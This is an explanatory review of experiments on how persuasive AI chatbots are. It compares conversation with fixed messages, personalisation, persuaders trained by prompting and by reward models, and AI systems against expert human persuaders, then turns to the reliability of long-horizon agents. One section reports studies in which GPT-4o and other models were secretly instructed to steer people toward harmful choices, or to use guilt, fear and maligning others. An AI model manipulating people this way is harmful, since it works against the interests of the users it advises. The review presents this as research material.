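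In the largest comparison, conversation was more persuasive than a message fixed in advance. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them of a position, and then rated the same statements again. The persuasive effect was the difference in average opinion afterwards between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

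In two of the experiments, some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o or its larger model GPT-4.5. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points (41%) further than its message did, and conversation with GPT-4.5 moved it 3.60 points (52%) further. These figures imply that the messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points, around two thirds as much as the conversations did.

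The ratios of 1.41 and 1.52 are not adaptivity gaps, because an adaptivity gap compares the best possible conversation with the best possible fixed message. There is no reason to think that 200 words from GPT-4o were the best fixed message anyone could prepare.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They had GPT-4 argue against the existing views of Americans on immigration (1,862 people) and on teachers bringing politics into the classroom (1,819 people). Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their background and opinions. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued with them. A fourth had six turns of motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing. Two control groups read or chatted about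 board games.

Most of these treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation had similar effects. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no detectable effect on attitudes about immigration. Argyle and colleagues had predicted that the generic message would do worst and the motivational interview best.

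In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) also found almost no difference between reading a fixed text and having a conversation, in a much smaller study conducted in Hebrew. They asked 200 people five yes-or-no questions about policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. A quarter of the participants then read a paragraph by GPT-4 on each question, and another quarter discussed all five with a GPT-4 bot on Telegram. The other half did the same with human partners. People changed 46 of 250 answers (18.4%) after reading GPT-4's paragraphs and 48 of 250 (19.2%) after chatting with the bot.

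This result is weak evidence against conversation. With so few answers, chance could easily hide a difference of several percentage points in either direction. Havin and Kleinman also counted every changed answer, including changes away from the bot's position. They had no group that answered twice without contact in between. Some people would probably have changed a few answers anyway, and those changes would make the two formats look more alike.

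A third null result comes from a test that did not measure whether conversation is more persuasive than a single message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between models and human persuaders from seven studies. The models' advantage over humans did not differ significantly between the eight comparisons that used single messages and the four that used interactive exchanges (p = .525), although the paper's own list of studies shows seven and five. If conversation made models and humans more persuasive by the same amount, that advantage would stay the same and the test would not detect the effect.

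When Hölbling and colleagues also accounted for the model and the topic, single messages did significantly worse than conversations. This is also weak evidence for conversation. They fitted five effects to 12 data points and warn that the analysis may be overfitted. All the comparisons involving GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages, and all those involving Claude used conversations. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health.

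### Why the results conflict

That leaves a very large study in which conversation clearly did better and a good medium-sized one in which it did not. One difference is how long people spent. The conversations in the British experiments averaged seven turns and nine minutes, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute. Argyle and colleagues deliberately kept their conversations short, and nobody spent more than a few minutes on any treatment. If persuasion builds up with exposure, spending nine minutes on any relevant material might persuade people more than reading for one minute.

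Time can't be the whole explanation, because chatting on Telegram also took much longer than reading paragraphs and had about the same effect. But those chats had to cover five topics, and a second model shortened the bot's messages and matched them to the participant's style, so the extra minutes may not have added much argument.

The number of facts in a conversation may matter more than its length. Hackenburg and colleagues told models to use different persuasion techniques and counted the fact-checkable claims in the resulting conversations. Across these conversations, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. At that rate, about ten extra claims would account for GPT-4o's advantage in conversation, and twelve for GPT-4.5's.

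The conversations probably did not contain that many extra claims. They averaged 5.6 claims each across all conditions, although one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 when told to concentrate on information. A 200-word message also contains some claims. So facts probably explain only part of the advantage. This estimate is rough, because a rate that holds across different styles of conversation may not hold between a conversation and a message.

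The American study suggests the same. Argyle and colleagues had another model summarise the main argument in each treatment in one sentence, and the summaries were largely alike. GPT-4 therefore made much the same argument across treatments, though it may have used more facts in some than in others. The exception was the motivational interview, in which they told GPT-4 not to introduce new arguments. That treatment depended most on the participant's replies and was the least effective. Similarly, in the British study, models told to draw out people's views before arguing did worse than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Responding closely to someone seems to help little, at least in a short exchange, if the persuader offers nothing new.

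*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to holding the facts constant. It gave people the same five arguments and five facts about recycling or public transport as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. The chatbot could adapt the order and wording to each participant, but the system tracked which facts remained and normally let people finish only after it had covered them all. Afterwards, 79% of people who chatted said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of those who read the essay. In both groups, 29% said they were more likely to act.

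Each of those two groups had only 14 people, so the percentages represent 11 people in one group and 4 in the other. Participants also reported their own change, and their answers may partly reflect how much they enjoyed the session. Still, if the effect on importance is real, extra facts cannot explain it. It could come from adaptation, from typing replies, or from spending longer on the subject.

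The choice of model is a less promising explanation. Both studies that found no advantage used GPT-4, which is older than the models in the British comparison, and a better model might make better use of replies. However, GPT-4.5 probably took about five times as much computing power to pretrain as GPT-4o, and its relative gain from conversation was only slightly larger. All of these models are now well behind the best systems. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a frontier system was more persuasive than expert humans, but both used conversation, so the comparison can't show how much less persuasive either would be with a message written in advance.

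The two results may also conflict less than they appear to. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between treatments, so an advantage of 2.94 points would have stood out. But if conversation increases a message's effect by 41 to 52%, it would add only about 1 to 2 points to an effect of 2.5 to 4 points, and their study could have missed an effect in much of that range. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against a large fixed advantage than against a proportional one. Still, the direct conversations did not look even slightly better than the generic messages, so there is no positive sign of a gain that the study missed.

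Conversation might also help more when people disagree for different reasons. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment from the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought the attempt was staged, while some Republicans thought it was an inside job. A five-turn conversation with a model reduced such beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with control participants, who either read a fact sheet about the attempt or chatted about something else. A single fact sheet can't adapt to which theory each reader believes. But because the comparison combines both kinds of control, it does not show how much better the conversation was than the fact sheet alone.

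*Just the facts* varied features of similar conversations with GPT-4 across eight groups and 1,297 people to find out what causes the reduction in conspiracy beliefs. The reduction persisted under most of the changes, so it does not seem to depend on getting one feature exactly right.

### Knowing the person in advance

Personalisation gives a fixed plan some of the benefits of feedback. If the resident learned from a neighbour that the councillor worries about heating bills, she could write the right letter without asking him anything. This would close the adaptivity gap just as well as live feedback, even though she had the information before she began.

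In practice, giving models information about people in advance has helped very little. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using it. They put a participant's initial rating and written reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included such information along with age, education, party and similar details, and trained a reward model to use all of this information when choosing replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, about 5% of the 9.4-point average effect of a conversation, and no method added more than 1 point.

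One reason may be that the conversation itself could reveal what worried someone, so the written reasons added little. But this can't explain why tailoring also failed to help GPT-4's single messages in the American study, which involved no conversation. The likelier reason there is that age, religion, party and a few survey answers don't predict well which argument will work. For example, the resident can't tell whether the councillor is thinking about heating or parking from knowing that he is a 58-year-old accountant.

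Knowing more about the other person makes persuasion more effective, at least in simulation. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on simulated people, called clients. A language model, DeepSeek-v3.2, played each client from a written profile and also scored the conversations on a nine-point scale. The tasks were to change a client's opinion in a debate, help a client seeking counselling, and persuade a client to do an everyday favour. The tested models did not normally see the profile. When they did, their persuasion scores rose by an average of 18.24%.

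They also gave two of the persuaders the profile of a different client, chosen to be as unlike the real one as possible. With DeepSeek-v3.2 as the persuader, the average score was 4.47 with no profile, 4.56 with the wrong one and 5.30 with the right one. For a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the wrong profile lowered the score from 4.05 to 3.74, while the right one raised it to 4.80. So the benefit came from information about the real client, and having more text contributed little.

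The profile helps so much partly because it contains the instructions for playing the client. No survey predicts what a real person will say that closely. Han and colleagues compared simulated clients with the people they were imitating, using 50 conversations with five volunteers. The persuasion scores correlated at about 0.45, so the simulation is a rough stand-in for people.

Han and colleagues also extended some of the debates to six turns, with five of the models, and scored them after every turn. The stronger models kept becoming more persuasive, while the weaker ones levelled off sooner and sometimes repeated themselves. This doesn't establish that strong models make better use of feedback, because scores for tailoring arguments stopped rising before scores for persuasion did. The later gains may have come simply from adding more arguments, as with the resident's longer letter.

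### An experiment that would isolate adaptation

The wrong-profile test has an equivalent in conversation. Two people with similar opinions on an issue take part. One talks to a model in the usual way. The other also types a reply at every turn, but receives the messages that the model wrote for the first person. Both read the same messages, and the experimenters can keep the time the same too, but the messages respond only to what the first person said.

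The second conversation may make no sense. Someone who has complained about parking will be puzzled to read "You're right that heating is expensive". If that person is then harder to persuade, the experiment has mostly measured the effect of seeming not to listen. The experimenters could tell the model never to refer directly to what people say, and to adapt only by choosing which argument to make next. The messages would then be easier to reuse in a second conversation, but the experiment would miss any persuasive effect of acknowledging people's concerns.

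Using messages meant for someone else can also understate how well a fixed plan could work. In the library example, borrowing the answer that suited another councillor succeeds 40% of the time, the same as guessing. Comparing that with 90% gives a ratio of 2.25, but the ratio is only 1.2 when the comparison is with the letter that answers all three objections. So the experiment also needs a fixed sequence of messages designed to work as well as possible across all participants, preferably chosen by testing many candidates on other people first.

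| Condition | Takes turns | Amount of text | Messages respond to this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Yes | Full | Yes |
| Another person's messages | Yes | Full | No |
| Best prepared sequence | Yes | Full | No |
| The same sequence as one long message | No | Full | No |
| Short message | No | Small | No |

Each step would then have a separate estimate. The value of adaptation would be the difference between the ordinary conversation and the best prepared sequence. The value of taking turns would be the difference between that sequence and the same text as one long message, and the value of volume would be the difference between the long message and the short one. None of the studies of real people described above included the conditions needed to separate all three.

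The British static comparison measured a difference of about 3 points between the top row and the bottom row. If adaptation accounts for a third of that, the experiment has to detect a difference of 1 point. Argyle and colleagues had roughly 300 people in each condition of each study, and could detect a difference of about 1.5 points at best. Halving the smallest difference an experiment can detect takes about four times as many people. That is expensive for most research groups, but feasible in an experiment as large as the one with 76,977 participants.

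## Being told, shown or scored: what improves a persuader in conversation

Suppose the resident has a month to get better at talking to sceptical councillors. She could read a description of a technique, such as asking about a councillor's worries before arguing with him. She could watch someone skilled use it, or read transcripts of conversations that went well. Or she could practise on volunteers and have someone score her attempts. Developers can teach a language model in similar ways. They can describe a technique in a prompt, train the model further to imitate examples, or use a reward model to score its attempts.

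### What it took to train counsellors

Motivational interviewing, the counselling technique that worked poorly for GPT-4 in the American study, is hard for people to learn too. In *A Randomized Trial of Methods to Help Clinicians Learn Motivational Interviewing*, Miller, Yahne and colleagues (2004) randomly divided 140 licensed professionals who treated addiction into five groups. Every group got a manual and a set of training videos, and one group got nothing else until after a test at four months. The other four attended a two-day workshop and spent about half of it practising. Afterwards, one had no further help, one received written feedback on recordings of their sessions, one had up to six half-hour coaching calls, and one had both feedback and coaching.

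The clinicians sent in recordings of sessions with real clients before the training and again 4, 8 and 12 months after it. Coders rated each recording overall from 1 to 7 and took five more specific measures, such as how often the clinician reflected back what a client had said instead of asking another question.

| Training | Overall rating before | Overall rating at four months | Clinicians with a usable recording at four months |
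|---|---|---|---|
| Manual and videos only | 3.65 | 4.13 | 23 of 23 |
| Workshop | 3.29 | 4.14 | 14 of 24 |
| Workshop and written feedback | 3.82 | 5.13 | 23 of 33 |
| Workshop and coaching | 3.79 | 5.04 | 28 of 34 |
| Workshop, feedback and coaching | 3.65 | 5.44 | 18 of 26 |

Across all six measures, clinicians with only the manual and videos did not improve significantly. Those who had just the workshop improved marginally, and the three groups that also had feedback, coaching or both improved a great deal. The workshop seemed to help at first, with the workshop-only group averaging 4.57 the next morning in interviews with actors playing clients, but four months later they averaged 4.14 with real clients. The other three groups all scored higher at four months than they had with the actors. Clients began to respond as the method intends only when clinicians had received both coaching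 and feedback after the workshop.

Written feedback was the closest this trial came to pure scoring. Each report compared a clinician's scores with experts' scores and a target level, and this feedback worked about as well as telephone coaching. But the clinicians who received it had also attended a workshop, so the trial doesn't show that scores alone would teach anyone. The workshop-only result is also uncertain, because ten of the 24 clinicians never sent a usable recording. Miller and colleagues asked for each clinician's best session, so the recordings show what people could do when they tried, which may be better than what they usually did.

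The clinicians were poor judges of their own skill. Before the training, their confidence in the method correlated only weakly with three of the coders' measures (between 0.17 and 0.33). Among those who called themselves good listeners, a smaller share of reflections were complex, meaning that they went beyond repeating the client's words. In an earlier pilot, trainees left a workshop believing they had mastered the method and were less interested in further training, although their recordings showed only modest gains. Miller and colleagues borrow a comparison with learning golf in dense fog, where the player feels the club hit the ball but never sees where it lands.

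Counsellors get live feedback from their clients' responses. The workshop taught clinicians which responses meant they were on the right track, in the hope that they would keep learning from clients. For most of the workshop-only group, this evidently wasn't enough. A client's defensiveness shows that something went wrong, but not that the last four questions should have been reflections.

*Learning Negotiations Skills* (Nadler, Thompson and Van Boven, 2003) compared four kinds of negotiation training: teaching principles, revealing information about the negotiation, drawing analogies between cases, and observation. The researchers measured how well people then negotiated and asked them to write essays about the task. Those who learned by observation improved the most but were the least able to explain what had helped them. The essays predicted performance well only among people who had learned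 by analogy.

This evidence that showing works better than telling is weaker than it sounds, because people who had learned principles did not perform significantly differently from any other group. Practice may also improve descriptive knowledge. In *A Look into the Mind of the Negotiator*, Van Boven and Thompson (2003) found that training through experience was more likely than instruction to give people an understanding of negotiation like that of negotiators who had reached the best possible deals.

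### Describing a technique to a model

Researchers can describe a technique to a language model in a few lines of text, so they can try many. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and most of the others described a technique from research on persuasion. The prompt to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion 2.29 points further than the basic prompt. The second-best prompt moved it 1.37 points further than the basic one.

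Two well-known techniques did significantly worse than the basic prompt: deep canvassing, which draws out people's views before arguing, and moral reframing, which connects a position to the listener's own values.

The advantage of facts has not held for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same information prompt in two experiments with 19,145 Americans, on immigration and the minimum wage. They measured how many percentage points a conversation added to the share of people who took the model's side, compared with people who had no such conversation.

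| Model | Basic prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4, first experiment | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4, second experiment | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Averaged over all the models, the information prompt made no difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helps Claude and Grok but hurts GPT. The loss for GPT is better supported, because it appeared in two successive models and the gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with their margins of error.

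They also had a model rate the conversations for ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with how far people changed their minds. Suggesting some action outside the chat had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the basic prompt. These suggestions may not have caused the change, since a chatbot may suggest signing a petition only after someone has been persuaded. Still, an instruction can displace something a model was already doing well. The basic prompt let GPT-5 choose its own approach, which apparently worked better than the one the researchers gave it.

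### Imitating successes and scoring attempts

Hackenburg and colleagues trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This raised the models' persuasive effect by 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The models did learn something from the examples, because their share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points.

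Scoring candidate replies worked better. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. This added 2.32 points to the open models' persuasive effect. It raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model only selected among the Llama's replies and didn't change how it wrote them.

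Imitation may have failed because of how the researchers chose the examples. A conversation can succeed because the persuader was skilful or because the other person was easy to persuade. If persuadability varies more than the quality of the conversations, the 9,000 biggest successes will mostly be conversations with persuadable people. Copying them would then teach a model to talk like an ordinary persuader. A reward model is also trained on failures, so it could learn what distinguishes good replies from bad ones with similar people.

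But the comparison was uneven. The reward model was trained on about six times as many conversations. It was also a version of GPT-4o, which is stronger than the smaller Llama whose replies it was choosing, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-4o's general judgment rather than from the scores. A simple control would be to have an ordinary GPT-4o pick the reply it considers most persuasive. If that also added two points, training on the 56,283 conversations would have contributed very little.

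Frontier models gained much less from the reward model, which made no difference in one experiment and added 0.80 points in another, for an average of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so picking the best of twelve helps less.

Extra facts seem to explain only a small part of the gain in the open models. The chosen replies added 1.15 fact-checkable claims per conversation. The researchers estimated a gain of 0.30 points per claim across prompts, so the added claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest could come from better-chosen arguments, or just from discarding off-topic replies.

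### Tactics the model already knew

Two other studies tested whether a model manipulates people more effectively when it is given a description of manipulative tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people consulted GPT-4o about imaginary decisions, either purchases or emotional problems such as a quarrel with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One version of the assistant tried to help. A second secretly tried to steer people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of tactics from the psychological literature.

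| Assistant | Moved to a harmful option, purchases | Moved to a harmful option, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures on purchases.)

The study detected no added benefit from the list of tactics, but it could easily have missed one. With six combinations of assistant and subject, each percentage is based on about 39 people making three decisions each, so a true difference of ten points in either direction would not be surprising. Despite its name, the goal-only assistant also had the participant's personality scores and instructions to reason about that person's beliefs, wishes and weak points before each reply.

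When making purchase decisions, 13.2% of participants with the goal-only assistant said, without being asked, that they had noticed signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the tactics. The groups were small, but the difference is what we would expect if the model used the tactics clumsily.

Akbulut and colleagues made a similar comparison with far more people. Explicit instructions to use manipulative cues made no significant difference on public policy, but they did matter for some other decisions. In simulated investment decisions, the model with those instructions was better than the goal-only model at strengthening views that people already leaned towards. In choices between food supplements, it was better at reversing people's views. The goal-only model did worse than static cards at strengthening views about supplements. The differences between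 the two models may not come from the cues alone, because the goal-only model was also told not to deceive.

In the policy conversations, people were less likely to shift towards the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it had maligned others or cast doubt on their surroundings. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the differences. A model might, for example, appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) also cautions that behaviour in a controlled laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

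GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro's pretraining data presumably included many descriptions of guilt, urgency and flattery, so a list of tactics added little. The clinicians in Miller and colleagues' study also gained little from their manual, but probably because they still couldn't do what it described after reading it, even though some of it was new to them.

### A weak technique or a weak performance

When a technique does badly in an experiment, the technique may be weak or the persuader may have used it badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a resident is trying to persuade a councillor, and that asking about his worries adds 6 points to the effect of her argument when she does it well. When she does it badly, it reduces the effect by 2 points, because the questions take up time and she doesn't use the answers. If she does it well a quarter of the time, her average gain is (0.25 × 6) − (0.75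 × 2) = 0, and an experimenter who saw only that average would call the technique useless. If training raised her success rate to three quarters, the same technique would add 4 points on average.

Telling the two explanations apart requires measuring both how well people carry out the technique and what it achieves. Miller and colleagues measured skill in detail but did not follow the clients to see whether they drank less. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions in detail. Their count of factual claims shows that models followed the instruction to supply information, but a count like this can't show whether a model that asked about someone's views made good use of the answer. Their experiments therefore show that prompting these models to use deep canvassing made them less persuasive in short text chats, but not that deep canvassing is a poor technique. Field experiments have found that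 human canvassers can produce lasting changes in attitudes through long conversations.

Akbulut and colleagues measured both cues and outcomes, which is better than measuring only one. The large increase in cues showed that the model was following its instructions, but not how good the cues were, because an appeal to guilt counts as one cue whether it is subtle or ridiculous.

In Chen and colleagues' results, the same information prompt helps one model and nearly halves the persuasive effect of another. Its 2.29-point advantage in the British experiments therefore depends on the model and on what that model would have done without the prompt, and isn't a fixed property of arguing with facts.

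*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides some evidence on how well these techniques work when skilled people use them. The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones they led with facts. This counts against the idea that the techniques fail only because models perform them badly. But the persuaders chose their own approach and described it themselves, and they had only a few short text messages in which to listen.

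### Experts against AI systems

The same work is the most thorough comparison of skilled people with AI systems. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. Three of the experiments measured opinion much as the earlier British experiments did, except that participants talked with either a human or an AI system and were not told which. These conversations typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The AI systems came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and all had the instruction to supply information.

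| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | The tournament, about 3 hours of conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
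| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems faced strong human persuaders. The tournament began with 1,154 people. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also helped choose the issues. Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none exceeded the average for the AI systems.

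The coaching combined all three ways of teaching. Debaters could read the AI's instructions, see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, and find out how far each of those conversations had moved the other person. They could also practise against it. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Compared with the AI systems in the same experiment, their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The table's 4.6 compares the uncoached debaters with an average over several experiments.)

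The coaching changed what the debaters did, much as feedback changed what Miller and colleagues' clinicians did, but any effect on the outcome was too small to establish. No group of debaters came back without coaching, so even the one point could have come from practice.

Coaching the debaters did not eliminate the AI's lead, but limiting the AI to roughly their message length and reply speed did. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. Under the limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, and its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, and those two ratings fell nearly twice as far as their ratings of how well it had understood them.

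In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. Such systems can therefore get people to act as well as agree. However, £1 is a small stake, and the canvassers normally work where people can see and hear them.

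Most of the effect on opinion had faded when the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again 5 to 10 months later. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

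### Whether supplying facts is a social skill

The AI was more persuasive than people mainly because it produced more text, and more facts, than a person can type. Several results suggest that it may have no special social skill. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, humans and AI no longer differed significantly in persuasiveness.

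The human results also suggest that social skill makes little difference in short text conversations, since otherwise some persuaders should have done much better than others. Within a typical group, the estimated spread between persuaders was only about 0.7 points, and the researchers detected no differences among the elite debaters. Professional canvassers, who had held thousands of conversations, did no better than the winners of an online tournament.

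But the number of claims can't fully explain the results. Going by the 54% increase, the coached debaters made only about four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. Either each of their facts was more persuasive, or something else they did helped. Extra claims may also have diminishing returns, since letting the AI make 25 more gained it 4.2 points, or 0.17 per claim. And GPT-5 did much worse when Chen and colleagues told it to rely on facts. Counting claims also doesn't measure the social skill of choosing which fact to offer a particular person.

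The contest also favored the AI in ways that have little to do with persuasion. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner would have prepared paragraphs to send. An experiment could give debaters and an AI the same library of paragraphs about an issue and let each choose one to send at every turn. If the debaters then persuaded people as well as the AI did, the AI's lead would have come from typing speed. If the AI was still more persuasive, it would be better at choosing what to send. A third group of participants could receive paragraphs picked at random from the library. If those worked just as well, persuading people in short text conversations would take hardly any social skill.

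## Delayed results and the problem of credit

Most of the persuasion experiments so far scored a conversation as soon as it ended, but the resident who spends a year with the budget official has to wait until February to see the result. The wait creates two difficulties that are easy to confuse. She has to keep doing the right things for a whole year, and she has to work out which of them made a difference. Either difficulty alone can defeat her. She might follow a good checklist perfectly without learning which items mattered, or know exactly what wins over officials and still forget to return a call.

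### Staying on course

Suppose that she has a 95% chance of handling each contact with the official correctly, that her mistakes are independent, and that one mistake ruins the year. Her chance of success over t contacts is 0.95^t, which is about 60% for 10 contacts and 0.6% for 100.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this calculation round to find how long a task can be before a system fails half the time. If p is its reliability per step, the length is

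H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If every step must succeed and failures are independent, the chance of completing a task falls to about half after 14 steps at 95% reliability per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Improving reliability from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible, though the improvement would barely show up in a test of single steps.

Her chances are much better if she can repair her mistakes. Suppose that at each contact she has a 5% chance of slipping if she is on good terms with the official and a 45% chance of recovering if she is not. In the long run, slips and recoveries must balance. If x is the share of the time she is on good terms with him, then 0.05x = 0.45(1 − x), so x = 0.9. Her chance of being on good terms gets close to 90% within about five contacts and is still 90% after 100. Halving her chance of slipping or doubling her chance of recovering would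 raise this to about 95%.

Some mistakes do end a relationship. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a state of permanent failure, which a system can enter only from an uncorrected error. Its illustrative figures include, at each step, a 3% chance of an error and a 5% chance that an uncorrected error becomes permanent. A system that never repairs its errors then has an 11% chance of surviving 100 steps. A 10% chance of repairing an outstanding error at each step raises the chance of survival to 44%, and a 50% chance of repair raises it to 77%.

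### Long runs with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models could keep carrying out a task correctly when they had all the necessary knowledge and a complete plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without reasoning, even the best of the seven models in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had usually made a mistake within 15 turns.

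Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the record had no errors, but they also got worse when it did. The researchers suspect pretraining is responsible, because a model that has learned to continue text plausibly will add more errors to a record that already contains them.

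Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also sum much longer lists in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, while large models that answered directly failed beyond about six. Newer systems have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing reasoning with answering directly.

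The running total is a strict test because the researchers counted a run as failed after any mistake, so the horizons they report don't reflect a model's ability to recover. But it is easy in one respect, because looking up numbers never requires a model to choose between two reasonable actions, as the resident must when the official stops replying.

### Recovery depends on what the world reports back

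*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI agents recover from mistakes, using 2,518 runs of programming, computer operation and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. After making one, agents solved the task only 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of runs they never noticed the mistake. A wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong.

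The resident's invented figures happen to fit that ratio, since her next step goes wrong with probability 0.55 after a slip and 0.05 otherwise. But the ratio alone doesn't determine how well she does. A system with a 1% chance of slipping and an 89% chance of recovering also has a ratio of 11, and it is on course 99% of the time. With an 8% chance of slipping and a 12% chance of recovering, the ratio is still 11, but the system is on course only 60% of the time.

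Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended on the task and on the feedback they received. Programming agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered because the software returned errors that revealed the problem. Agents operating a computer more often noticed a mistake but stayed stuck. *ASIWorld* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a simulated survival game. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, such as the game rejecting a building site, but they lost track of details they had read earlier when no error prompted them to look again.

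People rarely point out each other's social mistakes. If the resident misses a call in June, the official may just reply a little more slowly in July. She might never connect the two, or she might blame herself when he is slow only because he is on holiday.

It is also hard to tell whether agents become less reliable as a task goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Other researchers had inferred the opposite from how success rates decline with task length, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that this inference fails because it mixes tasks of different difficulty.

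The same mistake is possible with human relationships. Suppose half of all officials have a 1% chance of losing patience at each meeting and the other half have a 10% chance. The average risk among those still meeting falls from 5.5% at the first meeting to 2.2% at the twenty-first because most of the impatient officials have already left, even though no official has become more patient. Zhao proposed comparing repeated runs of the same task instead. In some of the data, this suggested that the risk rises during a task, but the result depended on assumptions that could not be tested with the data.

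### Which act helped

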